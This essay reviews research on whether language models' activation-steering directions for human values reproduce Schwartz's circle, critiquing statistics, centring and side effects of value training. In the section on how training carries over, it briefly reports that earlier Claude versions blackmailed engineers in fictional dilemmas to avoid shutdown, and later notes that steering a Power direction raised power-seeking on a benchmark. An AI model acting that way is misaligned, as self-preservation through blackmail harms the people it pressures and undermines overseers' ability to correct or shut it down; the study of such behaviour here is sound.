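Researchers can examine a model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes while processing text, instead of asking the model questions. Many concepts seem to correspond roughly to directions in these numbers. In a technique called steering, researchers add a concept's direction to the activations, which shifts the model's output towards that concept.

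Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested whether the directions for 20 values form Schwartz's circle. The 20 are his nineteen narrower values plus one for objectivity. The simplest version of their method goes like this:

1. For each value, collect 200 questions, each with one answer that expresses the value and one that is meant to be neutral. Keep a tenth of them for testing.
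2. Run the model on both answers and record its activations at one layer.
3. Subtract the neutral answer's activations from the other answer's, and average the differences. The result is the direction for that value.
4. Subtract the average of all 20 directions from each one.
5. Calculate the cosine of the angle between every pair of directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point opposite ways.
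6. Compare these 190 cosines with those for 20 points spaced evenly round a circle, using a rank correlation.

They also tried more elaborate methods. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, before and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The last column shows how much steering the model before instruction tuning raised the share of test questions on which it chose the answer expressing the target value.

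| How the method finds or applies a direction | Match to circle, before tuning | Match to circle, after tuning | Gain on target value, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference, using sparse features of the activations | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| Average difference in activations | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| Rotates activations towards the target | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 |
| Moves activations along a learned path | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 |
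| No steering, just activations for each value's answers | 0.22 | 0.13 | n/a |
| Trains a direction on preferences between answers | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |
| Trains a direction to make the target answer likelier | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
| Estimates the effect of one small training step | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 |

The methods in the last three rows hardly match the circle, yet two of them steer the target value about as well as the others. These methods search for any change that makes the model pick the right answer, and many directions do this without reflecting how the model represents the value. So a developer can't infer from successful steering that a direction captures what the value means.

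The best correlation, 0.51, explains about a quarter of the variation in the ranks. The test measures agreement with the theory's ideal circle, which people don't fit either, so a perfect score would be suspicious. A model that reproduced the swap of Benevolence and Universalism in people's ratings would score lower for it. A value learner would need to match data on people.

Abootorabi and colleagues report a probability below one in a trillion that the correlation of 0.51 arose by chance. That probability is too low, because the 190 cosines come from only 20 directions and are not independent. A better test would be to shuffle the names of the values many times and recalculate the correlation each time, and 0.51 would very probably still pass. They also got similar results with new examples and with paraphrased ones, and simple averaging gave 0.53 on a fresh sample with another model, Llama-3.1-8B.

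### How the examples and centring affect the result

Most of the examples come from a collection of arguments that crowdworkers labelled with values. Each argument supplied examples for at least 2.7 values on average. If the crowdworkers often assigned both Tradition and Conformity to the same arguments, the examples for these two values will be similar, and so will their directions. Part of the circle would then come from how people label arguments.

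Abootorabi and colleagues checked this with a new sample that favored arguments with a single label, and the best method's correlation on Qwen fell from 0.51 to 0.31. The result for unsteered activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, and they suggest that the change in the sample was responsible. But overlapping labels would inflate both figures, so a fall in both doesn't rule out overlap as a cause. Some overlap also remained, because only about half of the examples in the new sample had a single label.

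Step 4 is a form of centring, which changes what "opposite" means. All 20 directions probably share a large component, because each comes from the model comparing an argument for something with a reply that mostly disputes it. Removing this component makes sense, but it can turn similar directions into opposite ones. Suppose the shared component makes up 70% of each direction's squared length and the rest lies exactly on a circle. Before centring, opposite values would have a cosine of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so their directions would be moderately similar. After centring, the cosine would be −1.

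The same caution applies to the test of whether steering one value affects others. Abootorabi and colleagues steered the model towards each value and measured its accuracy on the questions for the other 19. They subtracted the average effect of each steered value and the average gain on each tested value. With the methods that matched the circle, the remainder was usually positive for neighbouring values and negative for opposite ones. With the other methods, this pattern was weak on Qwen and reversed on Llama.

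They describe this as steering that "suppresses" opposing values, but the effect is only relative to the average gain. Suppose steering towards Benevolence raised accuracy by 12 points on Universalism and 4 points on Power, and the average gain was 8. Subtracting this average would leave Universalism at +4 and Power at −4, even though steering had made the model more likely to choose the answers expressing Power. The order of the effects would still support the circle, but a developer who relied on the negative number would wrongly expect the model to choose those answers less often.

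### Size and instruction tuning

The match to the circle improved with size within each family of models. With simple averaging, it rose from 0.25 for the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 0.46 for the one with nine billion parameters. But general ability didn't reliably predict how well a model matched the circle. Gemma-4-31B reached only 0.38, less than a Qwen model about an eighth of its size. The strongest current models are far larger than any of these, and the trend is encouraging for them but doesn't establish how closely they would match.

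Every method that matched the circle matched it less well after instruction tuning, which nearly all the models people use have undergone. A developer who wanted a prior from a model's activations might therefore do better with a version from before this training.

However, in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) found the circle in an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave the model 26,334 questions that real users had asked chatbots, and had another model label which answers expressed each of the ten values. For each value, they calculated a direction: the difference between the average activations for answers that expressed the value and those for answers that didn't. They did this once with no special instructions and once with an instruction to prioritise the value, then extracted what the two directions had in common.

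On a flat map of these shared directions, Schwartz's four groups matched their predicted positions with an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7. But four points are easy to fit. If researchers can rotate, resize and flip the map, four random points will match the corners of a square with an R² of about 0.5 on average. The result for all ten values is better evidence, because Han and colleagues found that the match was significantly closer than for random arrangements. The differences between the two directions for each value didn't form a circle.

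### What else moves when a value changes

Abootorabi and colleagues changed activations directly, whereas developers usually change a model through its prompt or further training. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, measured the side effects of both. They generated 264 everyday scenes set in 12 countries and grouped 56 narrow values into Schwartz's ten. For each scene and each narrow value, a model wrote one action that expressed the value and one that went against it. Four models rated the actions before and after an attempt to strengthen Security or to weaken Power, Hedonism or Stimulation, usually through a prompt containing a few example decisions.

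In one scene, families line up for check-ups at a crowded health fair. A model's original response was to guide families to the right service and watch their children. After a prompt meant to weaken Power, its response was to let families manage on their own. The prompt made the model less helpful as well as less controlling. Chen and Shen selected this example because the change was large, so it isn't typical.

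For each pair of values, they calculated the correlation between their shifts across samples, then combined the correlations into one score, the "tax". The tax was between 0.09 and 0.15 for the prompts in the main experiments. By their formula, this corresponds to a typical correlation of only about 0.03 to 0.05. A few pairs were more strongly correlated, but most values shifted almost independently.

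Chen and Shen also say that their measure recovers Schwartz's circle without being given it. They placed each value's score at its position on the circle and found that the high scores were next to each other. This is weak evidence, because each score measures how strongly a value is linked to others but not which ones, so the scores can't reveal the order of the values. Conformity, Tradition and Security most often had high scores and are neighbours on the circle, but three values picked at random from the ten would be neighbours one time in twelve. Chen and Shen report no statistical test of the pattern, and they note that many of the strongest links connected distant parts of the circle.

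Another problem is that a model wrote each action to fit one of Schwartz's values. The actions for Conformity and Tradition probably both involve things like deferring to elders, so a prompt that changes how a model rates one set will tend to change how it rates the other. A fair test of the circle would need actions written without Schwartz's categories in mind, like the everyday behaviours that Skimina and colleagues took from an existing inventory.

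### Graphs of a model's values

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* that they are not. They gave two small models 125 fictional roles, such as an energy manager with a certain personality type, and asked yes-or-no questions about 17 dimensions. They also boosted features of the models' activations one at a time. They then used an algorithm to infer from the answers a graph of which dimensions affected which.

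They compared this graph with one that GPT-4o wrote based on Schwartz's theory. When one dimension changed, the dimensions that the model's own graph marked as affected also changed in 57% to 74% of cases, compared with 43% to 51% for GPT-4o's graph. In all four tests, the dimensions that GPT-4o's graph marked as affected changed less often than the unmarked ones.

GPT-4o's graph was useless for predicting these models, but this doesn't show that the models differ from people. Kang and colleagues had no human data, and GPT-4o may have been wrong about humans too. Several of the 17 dimensions, such as resilience and anxiety disorder, are not among the values in Schwartz's theory, and the theory doesn't specify how they should be related. The study does give developers a practical reason to measure side effects in the model they are using instead of deducing them from the theory.

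### How far value training carries over

In 2023, Yao and colleagues proposed in *Value FULCRA* that developers align models within a space whose dimensions are basic values. However, Chen and Shen cite *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs* (2025), by Choi and colleagues, as evidence that fine-tuning models towards particular values can amplify harmful behaviour. This is not very surprising, because a model trained to express Power strongly may also express the uglier things people do for power.

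Fine-tuning can shift a model's values even when nobody is trying to change them. In *VISA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on texts about subjects such as mathematics, medicine and law, and the models' scores on several dimensions of cultural values changed sharply. A developer who took a prior from a model would have to check it again after any further training.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how far training carries over to new situations. Earlier versions of Claude sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Training a model to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on one such test to about zero. Training on cases that closely resembled the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits.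 Giving advice about a dilemma is quite different from facing one, so the advice training seems to have changed something more general than the wording of the model's answers.

What a model learned earlier also affects this. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles they were supposed to follow, before the usual fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if the earlier documents had described different principles. There may therefore be no fixed pattern of side effects, like Schwartz's circle, that holds for every model.

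### Meaning or motivation

A model's directions for values could form something like a circle even if the model had learned only which words people use in similar contexts, and nothing about what people want. For example, "custom" and "obedience" often appear in the same kinds of sentence, and writers often contrast "custom" with "adventure". The best results in *Steering Geometry* came from models before instruction tuning, which are trained mainly to predict text, so text is evidently enough to produce a rough circle.

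The same explanation may apply to people's questionnaire answers. Someone who agrees that they follow their family's customs will probably agree that they do what they're told, partly because the two statements mean similar things. Arnulf and colleagues tested this in 2014 on surveys about leadership and motivation at work. They used software to measure how similar the items were in meaning, without looking at anyone's answers. These similarities explained 60% to 86% of the variance in the pattern of responses, although the method didn't work for a personality test.

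Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio found in 2007 that the relations between values in Schwartz's theory affected how quickly people made judgements about them. This suggests that the structure is present in people's memory and isn't just a product of how researchers analyse ratings. But words with related meanings also speed up judgements about each other, so similarity in meaning could also explain the result.

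Differences between countries are harder to explain by the meanings of words alone. In several eastern European countries, the values formed two groups instead of a circle, and the correlation between equality and proportionality also varied from country to country. If the circle came only from what the words mean, a good translation should produce it everywhere. Poor translations and different habits of answering could explain some of these differences, but probably not all of them.

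Opposite values are also more informative than neighbours. "Wealth" doesn't mean the opposite of "protecting nature", so if people who want one care less about the other, the meanings of the words can't explain it. But the human evidence is weakest for opposite values, because they barely correlate until researchers centre the ratings.

For language models, the two explanations overlap. Novels and newspapers contain many stories about ambitious people who neglect their friends, so a model could learn from text that Power and Benevolence conflict in people's lives. There is also evidence that the directions capture more than vocabulary. Han and colleagues extracted directions from English text, and adding them also raised the matching value scores when the model answered in Chinese, Spanish, French or Korean. Adding the Power direction made the model seek power more often on a benchmark of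 power-seeking, and adding the Benevolence direction made it do so less often. These results show only that each direction affects behaviour, not that conflicts between motives produced the circle.

Three kinds of test could help to separate meaning from motivation. Researchers could measure how similar the values' definitions are, then check whether the circle still predicts people's ratings, or a model's directions, among pairs with equally similar definitions. They could also use choices described without value words, for example by checking whether Ines spends fewer evenings helping her neighbours if she comes to care more about Power. Finally, they could train a model on tasks that express one value and test it on tasks that share no vocabulary or subject matter with the training tasks. The study by Kutasov and colleagues comes closest to this, but it concerned ethical behaviour in general,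 not the relations between particular values.

If a value learner's prior is based on what words mean, it will be wrong wherever people's priorities don't follow those meanings. Equality and proportionality are both about fairness, so a language model might predict that people's weights on them are strongly correlated. In Belgium, where the ratings hardly correlate, a learner that relied on that prediction would probably do worse than one that treated the two as unrelated.

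A developer can test whether a model has learned how people's values go together without settling what the model's own values are. They could give the model a person's country and some of that person's value ratings, ask it to predict the remaining ratings, and compare its predictions with ones based only on how similar the values are in meaning. The ratings should come from a survey completed after the model was trained, since published results may be in its training data. If the model correctly predicted that concern for Universalism goes with concern for Security more often in Romania than in Austria, it would have learned something about people that can't be inferred from the meanings of the words alone.
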